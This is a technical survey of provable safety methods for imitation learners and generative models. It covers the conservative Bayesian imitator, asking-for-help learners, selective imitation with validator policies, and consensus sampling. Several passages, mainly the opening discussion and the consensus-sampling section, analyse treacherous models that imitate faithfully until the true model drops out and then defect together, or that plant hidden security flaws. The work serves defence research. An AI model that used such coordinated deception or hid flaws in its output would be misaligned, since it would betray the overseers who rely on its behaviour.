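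The true model must also stay in the top set. Evan Hubinger asked what would happen if the hostile models imitated perfectly until the true model dropped out, then all defected together. Koen Holtman gave an example with 10^10 equally weighted models. With α = 10^(−4), the top set holds only 10^4 of them, chosen arbitrarily among the ties, so the true model has a one-in-a-million chance of being included. With α = 10^(−11), the set holds all of them, so the coordinated defection triggers a question.

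The lower bound on the probability that the true model stays in the set, 1 − α/w, supports the same warning. It is negative for the larger α, so it guarantees nothing there, and it is 0.9 for the smaller. Holtman added that if the defecting models kill the demonstrator, later questions return no action. The imitator then gradually discards every model that predicts an action, and it ends up doing nothing because that is now the correct imitation.

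### Kosoy's rule for deterministic demonstrators

The learner needs to ask fewer questions if hostile models hold only a small part of the prior. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, sketched a rule for this case with two actions, 0 and 1. The true model's prior weight is at least δ, so the learner discards any model with less. The hostile mass, ε, is an upper bound on the combined prior weight of all hostile models. At each decision, the learner considers only the models that have made no mistake so far and adds up the prior weight of those that favor each action, giving p₀ for action 0 and p₁ for action 1.

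- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it takes action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise it asks the demonstrator.

Suppose δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. With weights p₀ = 0.50 and p₁ = 0.30, the learner takes action 0. Even if all the hostile weight, 0.05, were on action 0, the harmless models would still give it 0.45, against 0.30 for action 1. At the next decision the weights are 0.41 and 0.39. Hostile models could account for that 0.02 lead, so the learner queries the demonstrator. If the demonstrator chooses action 1, the total remaining weight falls from 0.80 to 0.39.

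Each question of this kind removes about half of the remaining weight, so roughly log(1/ε) of them reduce it to the order of ε. After that, a question may remove only one model. Suppose the true model and five hostile ones remain, each with weight 0.01, and one hostile model dissents. The margin is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, which is less than ε, so the learner asks. This can happen ε/δ times, which is five here. The total is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

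In Christiano's case, hostile models hold almost all of the prior weight, so ε/δ is close to N and Kosoy's rule saves nothing. The rule can save a great deal where harmless models dominate, but it requires a stronger assumption. It can overrule the true model, which might be part of the 0.30 in the example, whereas any single model in the top set can block the conservative imitator.

The rule is safe only if the harmless models' predictions are safe even when wrong. In an earlier comment, Kosoy called a similar assumption cheating, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless model.

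Christiano agreed that the rule settles how many questions are needed for Bayesian predictors and deterministic demonstrators. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, a hostile model could carry out a betrayal through many small shifts in probability. Christiano expected the number of questions to grow as (ε/δ)² in that case, which would mean 25 instead of 5 in the example. Cohen was less sure that extending the result to such demonstrators would be routine, since probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

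### What Christiano left open

The largest uncertainty is the size of ε/δ, and Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2^100 or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective hostile one. At a billion questions a second, 2^100 questions would take about 40 trillion years.

Cohen guessed that the intended model would be shorter than a hostile one. He reasoned that a hostile model has to compute both what the demonstrator would do and when to deviate, so the part that does the first job should be simpler on its own. Christiano objected that a short program can generate a much longer one and run it, so a part may take more bits to describe than the whole. He added that if Cohen were right, a learner could use the simplest model and would need no other defence. Cohen agreed, and said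 that the work on a defence was for the case where his guess is wrong.

Kosoy suggested changing the prior to remove one advantage of hostile models. Any hypothesis about the world includes rules linking that world to the learner's observations, and a hostile model may be able to describe these rules unusually briefly. Kosoy's prior would not penalize any hypothesis for the length of these rules, up to a generous limit. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy replied that most flaws would raise or lower ε and δ together.

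Another problem is that consulting enough models for Kosoy's rule would multiply the computation needed for each decision by about ε/δ. Training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable model, and Christiano expected efficient systems to run one model most of the time. Kosoy thought an efficient algorithm could probably weigh several plausible hypotheses, but had only early ideas for building one.

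The rule also assumes that asking is always safe, which may not hold when many systems depend on the same kind of caution. If copies of one imitator ran hospitals and power stations, an event that made one copy stop might stop them all, and people would face more questions than they could answer. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of trillions of robots that all need supervision.

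### From ideal Bayesians to trained networks

Hubinger at first objected that the result assumed away the inner alignment problem by making the imitator a perfect Bayesian, whereas in practice developers train a network and cannot control what sort of model they get. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Bayesian updating here represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves pursue goals. That process could select a bad model, and the algorithm limits the chance that it does.

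Hubinger withdrew the objection as a misreading, but still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, differs from Bayesian updating. Shah also thought the result mostly does not address what makes the problem risky in practice.

Kosoy proposed approximating the top set with a population of networks and checking how well they agree. Hubinger expected networks from the same training process to behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. This is consistent with the experiments in which disagreement shrank as ensemble members got larger. Vlad Mikulik noted that the scheme gives no protection if all the top models share an error, whether because they coordinate or because of how the posterior is approximated. Cohen agreed and limited the claim to idealised Bayesian reasoning. Cohen also accepted Kosoy's point that the scheme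 ignores attacks through the physical side effects of running a model, since it only governs the model's output.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter defend the broader claim that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve a subroutine inside the imitator.

### Counting the chance of catastrophe

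In Christiano's case, a learner that always followed the majority would make only one mistake, at decision k. That is an excellent record by the usual standards of online learning, in which a learner improves as it acts, but those standards assume that later successes can make up for a mistake. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter standard in their work on avoiding catastrophe by asking for help.

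The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over T rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. Regret is the demonstrator's product minus the learner's, and the goal is for this difference to approach zero as T grows. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of only 1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

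The learner never observes the payoffs, because nobody can see how likely a catastrophe was, only whether it happened. It learns only from the demonstrator's answers. To apply them in other situations, it relies on local generalisation, which means that using the demonstrator's action from situation x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, there are problems on which the learner's regret approaches 1 if the share of rounds in which it asks a question tends to zero. On these problems, the learner is almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the demonstrator is certain to avoid. This holds even if the learner knows L and sees all the situations in advance.

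The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle. Both actions are safe at the borders, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

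Suppose L = 1 and there are 20,000 sections, a million rounds with random situations, and 1,000 questions. At least 95% of the sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 475,000 times. Each wrong guess carries at most a 0.0025% chance of catastrophe, and 0.00125% on average, but the probability of surviving all of them is only about 0.3%.

The impossibility result is consistent with the theorems about the Bayesian imitator, because those theorems assume that the demonstrator's prior weight stays fixed over time, whereas in the impossibility proof the number of possible demonstrators grows with T. The example has 2^20,000 possible demonstrators, so a uniform prior would give the true one a weight of 2^(−20,000), and the bound on questions would be useless at this length.

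### When asking is enough

The learner can succeed if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a class that is learnable online. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.

Some simple classes fail this condition, such as all rules of the form "brake if the gap is shorter than c". An adversary can force mistakes forever by always choosing a gap between the longest one known to require braking and the shortest one known not to. Plaut and colleagues can still handle this class if the situations are random enough that no narrow range of gaps is too likely. A finite VC dimension is then sufficient. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the policies can produce every combination of the two actions, and it is 1 for the braking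 rules.

The algorithm combines two safeguards:

1. It gives weights to a finite set of policies that approximates the class. In a random sample of rounds it asks the demonstrator and lowers the weight of every policy that was wrong. In the other rounds it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy proposes.
2. It acts only if the demonstrator chose the same action in an earlier unfamiliar situation within a distance r, and otherwise asks.

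The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the chance of catastrophe to L × r. With one-dimensional situations and T rounds, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/3) and r shrinks as T^(−2/3). If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner makes 100 mistakes in a million rounds, and each adds at most 0.01% to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1%. The learner asks roughly 100,000 questions.

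The result weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives a regret of about 0.52 after a million rounds, even though the learner asks for help in 72% of them. The proof also fails without the distance check. Without local generalisation, any wrong action could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding every mistake can be impossible even when the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations are suitably random.

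### Earning reward, and acting with nobody to ask

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little, so Plaut and colleagues add a reward for doing the task in their later paper on irreversible environments. In their example, the learner must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. By the time it learns which is better by trying one, it can't switch, but a demonstrator can show it beforehand.

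The proof splits the lost reward into the part lost by choosing worse actions than the demonstrator would in the same situations and the part lost by ending up in worse situations. If the demonstrator's actions have similar effects in similar situations, the avoidance result bounds both parts, and the total loss is at most about T times the bound on avoidance regret. This limit grows at the same rate as the number of questions. After a million rounds, that rate gives a loss of about 32,000 out of a possible million in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten.

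An earlier result by Kosoy (2019) covers only finitely many states, but the learner can surpass its demonstrator. The learner approaches the best possible reward if the demonstrator takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) combines a reward guarantee with the Bayesian approach. Its agent has a universal prior and hands control to a trusted demonstrator when its uncertainty suggests that optimising is risky. The agent's average loss relative to the best available demonstrator tends to zero, and its own optimising policy does not trigger any given event with a short enough description until a demonstrator has done so. The paper leaves open how to approximate the agent on a computer and how to prevent it from creating unsafe successors.

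Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that has no demonstrator. In each round the learner either abstains, for a reward of 0, or runs an existing policy, which can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one central, familiar situation, and its reward changes gradually with distance from that situation.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. A learner that always runs the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant situations are common enough. But if every situation is far away, no learner can safely find out whether the policy works there or guarantee that its average regret tends to zero.

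The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region whose radius grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. It divides the region into small cells and keeps running the policy in each cell until the results show that the policy does harm there, so it learns from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret tends to zero, but slowly. Even in one dimension and ignoring constants, the bound on total regret after a million rounds is about 1.9 million, which is more than the one million that a learner could lose at most by always abstaining.

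### Where the two approaches meet

The Bayesian imitator and the distance-based learner both query a demonstrator before acting in doubtful cases, so they can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. Both need a demonstrator who is available and safe, and whose policy is among the candidates they include. They may also make a very large number of queries before they can act without help.

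The distance check protects against hostile models because it applies whichever policy proposes an action. A single betrayal can therefore add at most L × r to the chance of catastrophe. This bound doesn't require an estimate of the hostile mass, but it does depend on the claim that the same actions are acceptable in nearby situations.

That claim depends on how one measures distance. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm for spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm then call for different decisions despite their similar size, so a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The learner must be able to find the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case without error, though it does not need to know the whole measure. Plaut and colleagues compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

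## What is proved for a learner that must decide when to stop in a changed environment

A learner with nobody to ask may still have recordings of the demonstrator in the environment where the imitator will run. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues proposed selective imitation, which uses such recordings to decide in advance when the imitator should stop. The learner receives demonstrations from a training environment, which include the demonstrator's actions, and recordings from a new environment, which contain only the states that the same demonstrator passed through. For example, a carmaker might have full steering data from its own fleet in one city. In another city, it might have only public dashcam footage, which shows where drivers went but not how they turned the wheel.

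The effects of actions may differ in any way between the two environments. For example, the same braking command leads to a different next state on ice than on dry road. But the basic version of the scheme assumes that the demonstrator's policy is the same in both environments, so the same state always calls for the same behaviour. The learner never observes any costs and cannot practise in the new environment beforehand.

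The learner produces a policy and a stopping rule. Before each action, the rule determines from the run so far whether to continue. For a chosen tolerance ε, completeness means the chance of a false alarm during a run in the training environment is at most ε, and soundness means the stopped regret in the new environment is at most ε. Stopped regret is the imitator's expected cost before stopping minus the demonstrator's expected cost, which is also counted only until the rule would have stopped the run.

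Neither requirement limits how often the imitator stops in the new environment. If the two environments have no states in common, the demonstrations may contain no information about the right actions, and stopping at once may be the only safe choice.

### Single decisions under an arbitrary shift

Both requirements come from PQ learning, which *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced for single decisions. A learner sees labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled examples from another distribution, Q. It then has to label examples from Q, but it may reject some instead. It must rarely reject examples from P and rarely mislabel examples from Q. Q can be any distribution. For example, a system that learned to spot abnormal lung scans before 2019 might have to deal with scans of COVID patients.

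The limit on rejections applies to P because no fixed limit could hold for Q. If P and Q do not overlap, the learner may have to reject everything drawn from Q. In general, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

The unlabelled examples matter because an adversary who finds one mistake can fill the test set with slightly altered copies of it. Each copy looks ordinary on its own, so the attack is noticeable only when the copies are seen together. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with classifiers for eight handwritten lowercase letters. They took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides what to reject without seeing the test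 set, failed on these copies, although it did very well when the test set contained capital letters. A simple alternative kept both errors and needless rejections low in both tests. It trained a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected whatever clearly came from the test set.

The proof is for an algorithm called Rejectron, which starts with a classifier h, from a given class, that fits every training example. It then searches that class for a second classifier that also fits every training example but disagrees with h on as many test examples as possible. From then on, it rejects any example that the two label differently. It repeats the search on the remaining test examples until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test set. Each round removes more than that fraction, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

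If the true labelling rule belongs to the class, it is one of the possible rivals, so when the search ends, at most a fraction ε of the test examples are both accepted and mislabelled by h. The learner also rejects few examples from P. No rival contradicts h on a training example, so the learner accepts all the training examples, and a rule built from so few classifiers is unlikely to do that while rejecting many new examples from P.

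With n examples of each kind, both rates fall roughly as √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension of the class. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and 95% confidence, the theorem limits rejections on P to about 10% and errors on Q to about 20%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on √(d/n) for every class. Without a shift, the error would fall much faster, as d/n.

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting classifier in a class, which can be intractable even for simple classes. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) compare PQ learning with a seemingly easier task, in which the learner may reject a whole test set but not single examples. They prove that, if P can be any distribution, an efficient method for either task gives an efficient method for the other.

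Both tasks are hard even for halfspaces, rules that separate two classes by a flat boundary. An efficient method would also learn DNFs, a class of logical formulas for which researchers have long failed to find an efficient learning method. Klivans and colleagues show that halfspaces are no longer hard if the learner can request labels for examples of its choice before it sees the test set. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a PQ learner that fits its classifier by polynomial regression and then builds the rejection rule by repeated filtering.

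### Why deciding step by step needs too much data

One could apply Rejectron separately to each of the H decisions in a run (H was written T in the earlier bounds) and stop at the first rejected state. Goel and colleagues analyse this method for a deterministic demonstrator with two actions.

The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the demonstrator take the same actions until the imitator first departs, so their runs have the same probabilities up to that point. Error rates measured on the demonstrator's recordings therefore also apply to the imitator's own runs up to the first departure. If the imitator departs without stopping, the proof counts the cost of the whole run as C, the largest possible, so any errors that compound afterward cannot make the bound worse.

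Suppose the rule for each step has tolerance γ. In the training environment, the chance that a given step brings the first stop or the first undetected mistake is at most 3γ, so the false-alarm rate over a run of H steps is at most 3Hγ. In the new environment, the regret is at most 2HγC. These bounds stay fixed as runs get longer only if γ shrinks as 1/H. The amount of data Rejectron needs grows as 1/γ², and therefore as H². Runs of 100 steps would need about 10,000 times as many demonstrations as single decisions.

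This penalty remains even if C does not grow with the length of the run. Foster and colleagues' whole-run analysis shows that, in that case, cloning in an unchanged environment needs no extra demonstrations for longer runs.

### Validators for whole runs

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, also works with whole runs. It first finds the consistent policies, those in its class Π that reproduce every action in the demonstrations. These include the demonstrator's policy if it is in Π. The algorithm takes any consistent policy as the base policy and selects a few others as validators. The imitator follows the base policy until any validator would take a different action, then stops.

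Suppose three driving policies fit all the demonstrations from dry roads but differ on snow. The base policy keeps its speed, policy A slows down as soon as the road turns white, and policy B slows down only behind a braking car. On one winter recording, A first disagrees with the base policy at step 12 and B at step 40. If the demonstrator drives like B, validator A stops the imitator well before it makes a mistake. If the demonstrator drives like A and B is the only validator, the imitator takes 28 wrong actions before it stops.

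The algorithm needs a small set of validators that makes the imitator stop early enough, whichever consistent policy is the demonstrator's. If every consistent policy were a validator, the imitator would never stop too late. But a large policy class contains consistent policies that disagree with the base policy in almost any state missing from the demonstrations, so the imitator would keep stopping even in the training environment.

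The base policy and its validators form an ensemble. SeqRejectron chooses the validators by how they disagree with the base policy on recordings from the new environment, rather than relying on random starts or resampled data for diversity.

### Why about 1/ρ validators are enough

One fixed small set of validators may not work against every consistent policy, so SeqRejectron draws its validators at random. Goel and colleagues prove that for any ρ between 0 and 1, there is a way to draw K validators, where K is 1/ρ rounded up, so that they are late on less than a fraction ρ of the recordings on average, whichever consistent policy is the demonstrator's.

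The proof uses a game in which a challenger picks a consistent policy and an opponent picks K validators. The challenger's score is the share of recordings on which the validators are late for that policy. Both players may choose at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the expected score under best play is the same whichever player reveals their probabilities first, so it is enough to show that the opponent can keep the score low after seeing the challenger's probabilities.

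The opponent can do this by drawing K validators with those same probabilities. On any recording, the validators are late only if the challenger's policy disagrees with the base policy strictly before all of them do. Since all K + 1 policies are drawn in the same way, each is equally likely to be the one that disagrees strictly first, so the validators are late with probability at most 1/(K + 1), which is less than ρ. For example, if five such policies first disagree at steps 12, 30, 30, 41 and 57, the one that disagrees at step 12 is the challenger's with probability 1/5.

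This symmetry, called exchangeability, holds for runs of any length and policy classes of any size, so K does not depend on either.

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable way of drawing validators exists, but not how to find it. To find one, Goel and colleagues simulate the game over many rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws K validators according to its current weights on the consistent policies, then increases the weights of policies for which those validators were late. At the end, it picks one of these sets of K validators at random.

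Keeping a weight for every policy is impractical when the class is large. The algorithm can instead use a solver for multiple-instance learning, which here searches for a policy that disagrees with the base policy at least once in certain stretches of the recordings. Goel and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build or approximate such a solver in practice. Applying Rejectron step by step needs more data but is easier to compute, because it requires only a more standard solver.

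### The guarantee in numbers

A single draw of validators can exceed a bound that holds on average, so SeqRejectron draws several sets and combines them. Let η be the largest acceptable share of recordings on which the validators are late, and set ρ = η/2. Each set then exceeds η with probability below one half, and the combined set exceeds it only if every individual set does. If δ is the accepted probability that the whole guarantee fails, log₂(5/δ) sets, rounded up, are enough.

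Let V be the total number of validators, which is at most log₂(5/δ) times 2/η, with both factors rounded up. Let m be the number of demonstrations, n the number of state-only recordings, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. Define

Z = (V + 1) log|Π| + log(5/δ).

If we ignore a small error from computing the sets approximately, Theorem 3.1 guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

false-alarm rate ≤ 2Z/m

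stopped regret ≤ C(η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n).

The first bound depends on how many combinations of base policy and validators the algorithm could have chosen. If a combination would stop more than a fraction Z/m of the demonstrator's training runs, the chance that it stops none of the m recorded ones is at most e^(−Z). This is small enough for a union bound over all |Π|^(V+1) combinations. The first bound contains Z/m twice because the imitator may also depart from the demonstrator before any validator disagrees.

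With log|Π| = 20 (about 485 million policies), δ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and 84,000 trajectories of each kind, the algorithm draws seven sets of 20, so there are up to 140 validators and Z is about 2,825. The false-alarm rate is at most 6.7%. The regret is at most 0.100 + 0.082 + 0.101 = 0.283, or about 28% of the maximum cost.

With the same data, a different η would not reduce the regret bound much. Doubling or halving η raises it to about 33%, although doubling also halves the bound on false alarms, because it halves the number of validators. Four times as much data, with η = 0.05, halves both bounds. The learner would need about 67 million trajectories of each kind to limit regret to 1% of the maximum cost. The lower bound for PQ learning implies that the number of labelled demonstrations must grow as 1/ε².

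These figures also depend on a small policy class. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^(16,000,000) possible settings. Counting each as a separate policy gives log|Π| of about 11 million, and the original bounds would then require about 47 billion trajectories of each kind. This overestimates the number of policies because many settings produce the same one. If the network has separate parameters for each step, log|Π| also grows with H.

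Even so, the size of the class matters less here than for the conservative Bayesian imitator. SeqRejectron's data requirement grows only with log |Π|, while the imitator's bound on questions grows as |Π|⁴ under a uniform prior. But SeqRejectron has an easier problem, because it learns from many independent runs and sees states from the new environment before acting there.

Goel and colleagues give a separate bound on how often the imitator stops in the new environment, which the theorem does not limit. The bound is based on the total variation distance between the demonstrator's state sequences in the two environments. In the example, the stopping rate is at most about 32% plus that distance. Most of the 32% allows for runs in which the imitator's mistakes take it off the demonstrator's path before any validator disagrees.

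### Demonstrators that act partly at random

Stopping at the first disagreement doesn't work for stochastic policies. One policy may turn left with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, and a difference this small is no reason to stop. But many small differences can add up over a long run.

SeqRejectron therefore measures disagreement by the squared Hellinger distance. For two policies that give action a probabilities p(a) and r(a), it is

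1 − Σₐ √(p(a) r(a)).

The distance is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. The algorithm adds up the distances between the base policy and each validator along the run, and stops the imitator once any of these sums exceeds a threshold θ. (For the Bayesian imitator, θ was the probability of asking. Here it is a fixed number.)

Suppose θ = 0.1. If the base policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each, and a validator gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is about 0.005 per step, so the imitator stops at the 20th such step. If the base policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the validator gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.4 and the imitator stops immediately.

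The set of consistent policies also has to change, because when policies are stochastic, usually more than one could have produced the data. The base policy is now the one that gives the demonstrations the highest probability, and the validators come from the policies that fit the demonstrations almost as well.

Raising θ lowers the bound on the false-alarm rate but raises the bound of 3(θ + η) on the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's runs up to the stop. With θ = η = 0.01 and the same class and confidence as before, the distance bound limits regret to about 35% of the maximum cost. Keeping false alarms below 6.7% as well would require about 650 million labelled demonstrations, compared with 84,000 for deterministic policies.

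In general, the number of demonstrations this analysis requires grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies it by 32. Goel and colleagues prove that the number must grow at least as fast as 1/ε³ for any learner that takes its base policy from the class, as SeqRejectron does.

The proof uses a problem with a single decision. The new environment contains only d states, which together make up a share 2ε of the training data. In each state, the demonstrator favours one of two actions, choosing it with probability 1/2 + 4ε, and the other action gives a loss of 1. The learner may stop only in states that make up a share ε of the training data, so it must act in about half of the d states. Finding the favoured action in one state takes on the order of 1/ε² examples of that state. Each state makes up only a share 2ε/d of the data, so the learner needs on the order of d/ε³ training examples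 in total.

### Handing over to the demonstrator

Because the stopped regret ignores what follows the stop, an imitator could drive a car onto black ice at high speed, stop acting just before the skid, and incur no regret. Goel and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the switched regret, for settings where a demonstrator can take over. It is the expected cost of the full run when the imitator acts until the stop and the demonstrator acts afterwards, minus the expected cost when the demonstrator acts throughout. If the imitator hands over too late for the demonstrator to prevent damage, the switched regret includes that damage.

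For stochastic policies, the bound on the Hellinger distance also limits this measure. The demonstrator controls both runs after the handover, so the distance between the full runs is no greater than the distance at handover. For deterministic policies, an imitator that stops before it first departs from the demonstrator's policy has acted exactly as the demonstrator would have, so handing over adds no loss.

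The bound on switched regret can be better than the bound on stopped regret. When the demonstrator's random choices have little effect on the cost of a run, the amount of labelled data needed for low switched regret grows only as 1/ε³, which matches the lower bound. Goel and colleagues could not prove the same for stopped regret, because the relevant measure of randomness would depend on the stopping rule the algorithm learns. They leave open whether a different algorithm or analysis would close the gap.

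The definition assumes that the demonstrator takes over at the next action. A human driver who needs several seconds to react could not do that.

### When no policy in the class matches the demonstrator

All these bounds assume realizability. Without it, there may be no policy in the class that fits every demonstration, or the policies that do may not include the demonstrator's. Goel and colleagues also prove a result for deterministic policies in this case. Let Δ be the misspecification, meaning that the policy in the class closest to the demonstrator departs from the demonstrator during a run with probability at most Δ in both environments.

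The modified algorithm uses as its base policy the one that departs from the demonstrator in the fewest training runs. Validators may now contradict some demonstrations, but the algorithm penalises them for it. It also uses a single set of validators instead of combining several, because each extra set would add false alarms from misspecification. As a result, the guarantee holds on average over the random draw of validators.

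With unlimited data, the bounds on the false-alarm rate and on regret as a share of C are both about 2√Δ. If Δ is 1%, each bound is about 21% with ten validators. To reduce both to 2%, Δ would have to be 0.01%. Such values are hard to achieve because Δ refers to whole runs. A policy that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps departs from the demonstrator in about 1% of 100-step runs.

A square root of this kind also appears in PQ learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when the best classifier in the class has an error rate of up to η on both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections are both below √(η/8). If η is 1%, that limit is about 3.5%.

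The result for misspecified classes also applies when the demonstrator in the training recordings differs from the one in the new environment, as with dashcam footage from many drivers. The class must then contain a policy that behaves like the first demonstrator in the training environment and like the second in the new one. Regret is measured against the second demonstrator.

### A test on a simulated lander

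Goel and colleagues tested the stochastic version in LunarLander, a simulation of landing a small spacecraft on a pad. The training environment had no wind and gave the craft a weak initial push. The new environment had a rightward wind and a stronger push. The demonstrator was a neural controller tuned to land in the wind. In each of 20 trials, the learner received 30 labelled trajectories without wind and 30 state-only trajectories with wind.

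The experiment used a heuristic instead of the proved construction because there is no known efficient way to compute the validators for stochastic policies. The heuristic sampled a pool of policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations, then repeatedly picked the one with the largest total Hellinger disagreement with the base policy on the windy recordings, until it had three validators.

As θ increased, the handover rate fell steeply to almost zero without wind, but much more slowly with wind. Goel and colleagues report that, with θ at about 2, the imitator reliably detected the change and handed over to the demonstrator. At higher thresholds, it handed over less often in the wind, and the cost approached that of plain cloning. Adding validators raised the handover rate, mainly in the wind, but the effect soon levelled off.

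The theorem does not explain this success. The squared Hellinger distance can never exceed 1, so the theorem's upper bound of more than 6 at θ = 2 adds no information. The experiment also compared thresholds by their cost in the wind, but a learner in the setting of the theorems would not observe that cost.

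## What is proved for generative models that answer only where several of them agree

Selective imitation needs recordings of the demonstrator in the new environment, and the conservative Bayesian imitator needs a demonstrator it can ask. A system that returns one answer at a time, such as a language model, needs neither if there are several trained models to compare. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that combines k models, returns an answer only if enough of them could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise abstains.

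The main assumption, which replaces realizability, is that at least s of the k models are safe for the given prompt. Nobody has to know which models are safe, and the others may behave in any way. The method is meant for harms that people cannot reliably find by inspecting an answer, such as a security flaw planted in a program. It requires that each model can compute the probability that it would produce a given answer, including one written by another model.

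### How consensus sampling works

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each model gives to this answer. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest values divided by the mean of all k.
3. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and three possible answers, with s = 2 and R = 3.

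| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two lowest | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

A single round returns A with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. It never returns C, which only Model 3 supports. A round fails with probability 0.5, so all three rounds fail with probability 0.125. Over the whole procedure, A appears with probability 0.525 and B with probability 0.35.

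### Why the risk is bounded

Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and let a model's risk be the probability that its answer is in U. The chance that one round draws and accepts a particular answer is the mean of all k probabilities times the acceptance ratio, which leaves the mean of the s lowest. This is no greater than the mean over any other s models, including the s with the lowest risk. Adding up over the answers in U, one round returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at most the average risk of those s models. There are at most R rounds, so

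risk of consensus sampling ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

The proof holds for every U, so the designer does not need to define safety. It also holds when the models disagree, because disagreement leads only to abstention.

There is another way to see where R comes from. Kalai and colleagues show that the output has the same distribution as in a procedure that draws R drafts from the s safe models alone. The remaining models influence only which draft, if any, is output. With R = 3, the worst possible result is therefore the worst of three drafts from safe models.

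For a single answer, this bound is much stronger than the one in the Bayesian imitator's theorem on unlikely events, which shrinks only with the logarithm of the event's probability. If the safest models have a risk of one in a billion, ten rounds raise it to at most one in a hundred million. But the bound is a multiple of the safest models' own risk, so it is useful only if that risk is tiny. In a talk about the method, Adam Kalai (2025) put the chance of jailbreaking today's models at perhaps 5% and said that multiplying such a figure by ten gives a guarantee of little use.

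### How often it abstains

Let Z be the sum, over all possible answers, of the mean of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to each answer. A single round succeeds with probability Z, so the probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R. In the example, Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. More rounds reduce abstention but raise the bound on risk. The true multiple of the safe models' risk grows more slowly than R and never exceeds 1/Z. In the example, this multiple is at most 1.75 after three rounds and at most 2 with unlimited rounds.

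Z depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum over answers of the smaller of their two probabilities, which is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9 for Models 1 and 2. If a majority of the models are safe and at most one is not, Z is at least the overlap of the best-matched safe pair divided by s. In this example that lower bound is 0.45, so the probability of abstaining is at most 0.55³, or about 17%, whatever probabilities Model 3 assigns. The probability reaches that maximum if Model 3 always answers C. Where more models may be unsafe, the bound uses the overlap of a group of safe models that outnumbers the unsafe ones by one. Without a safe majority, the unsafe models can make the system abstain every time, although the bound on risk still holds.

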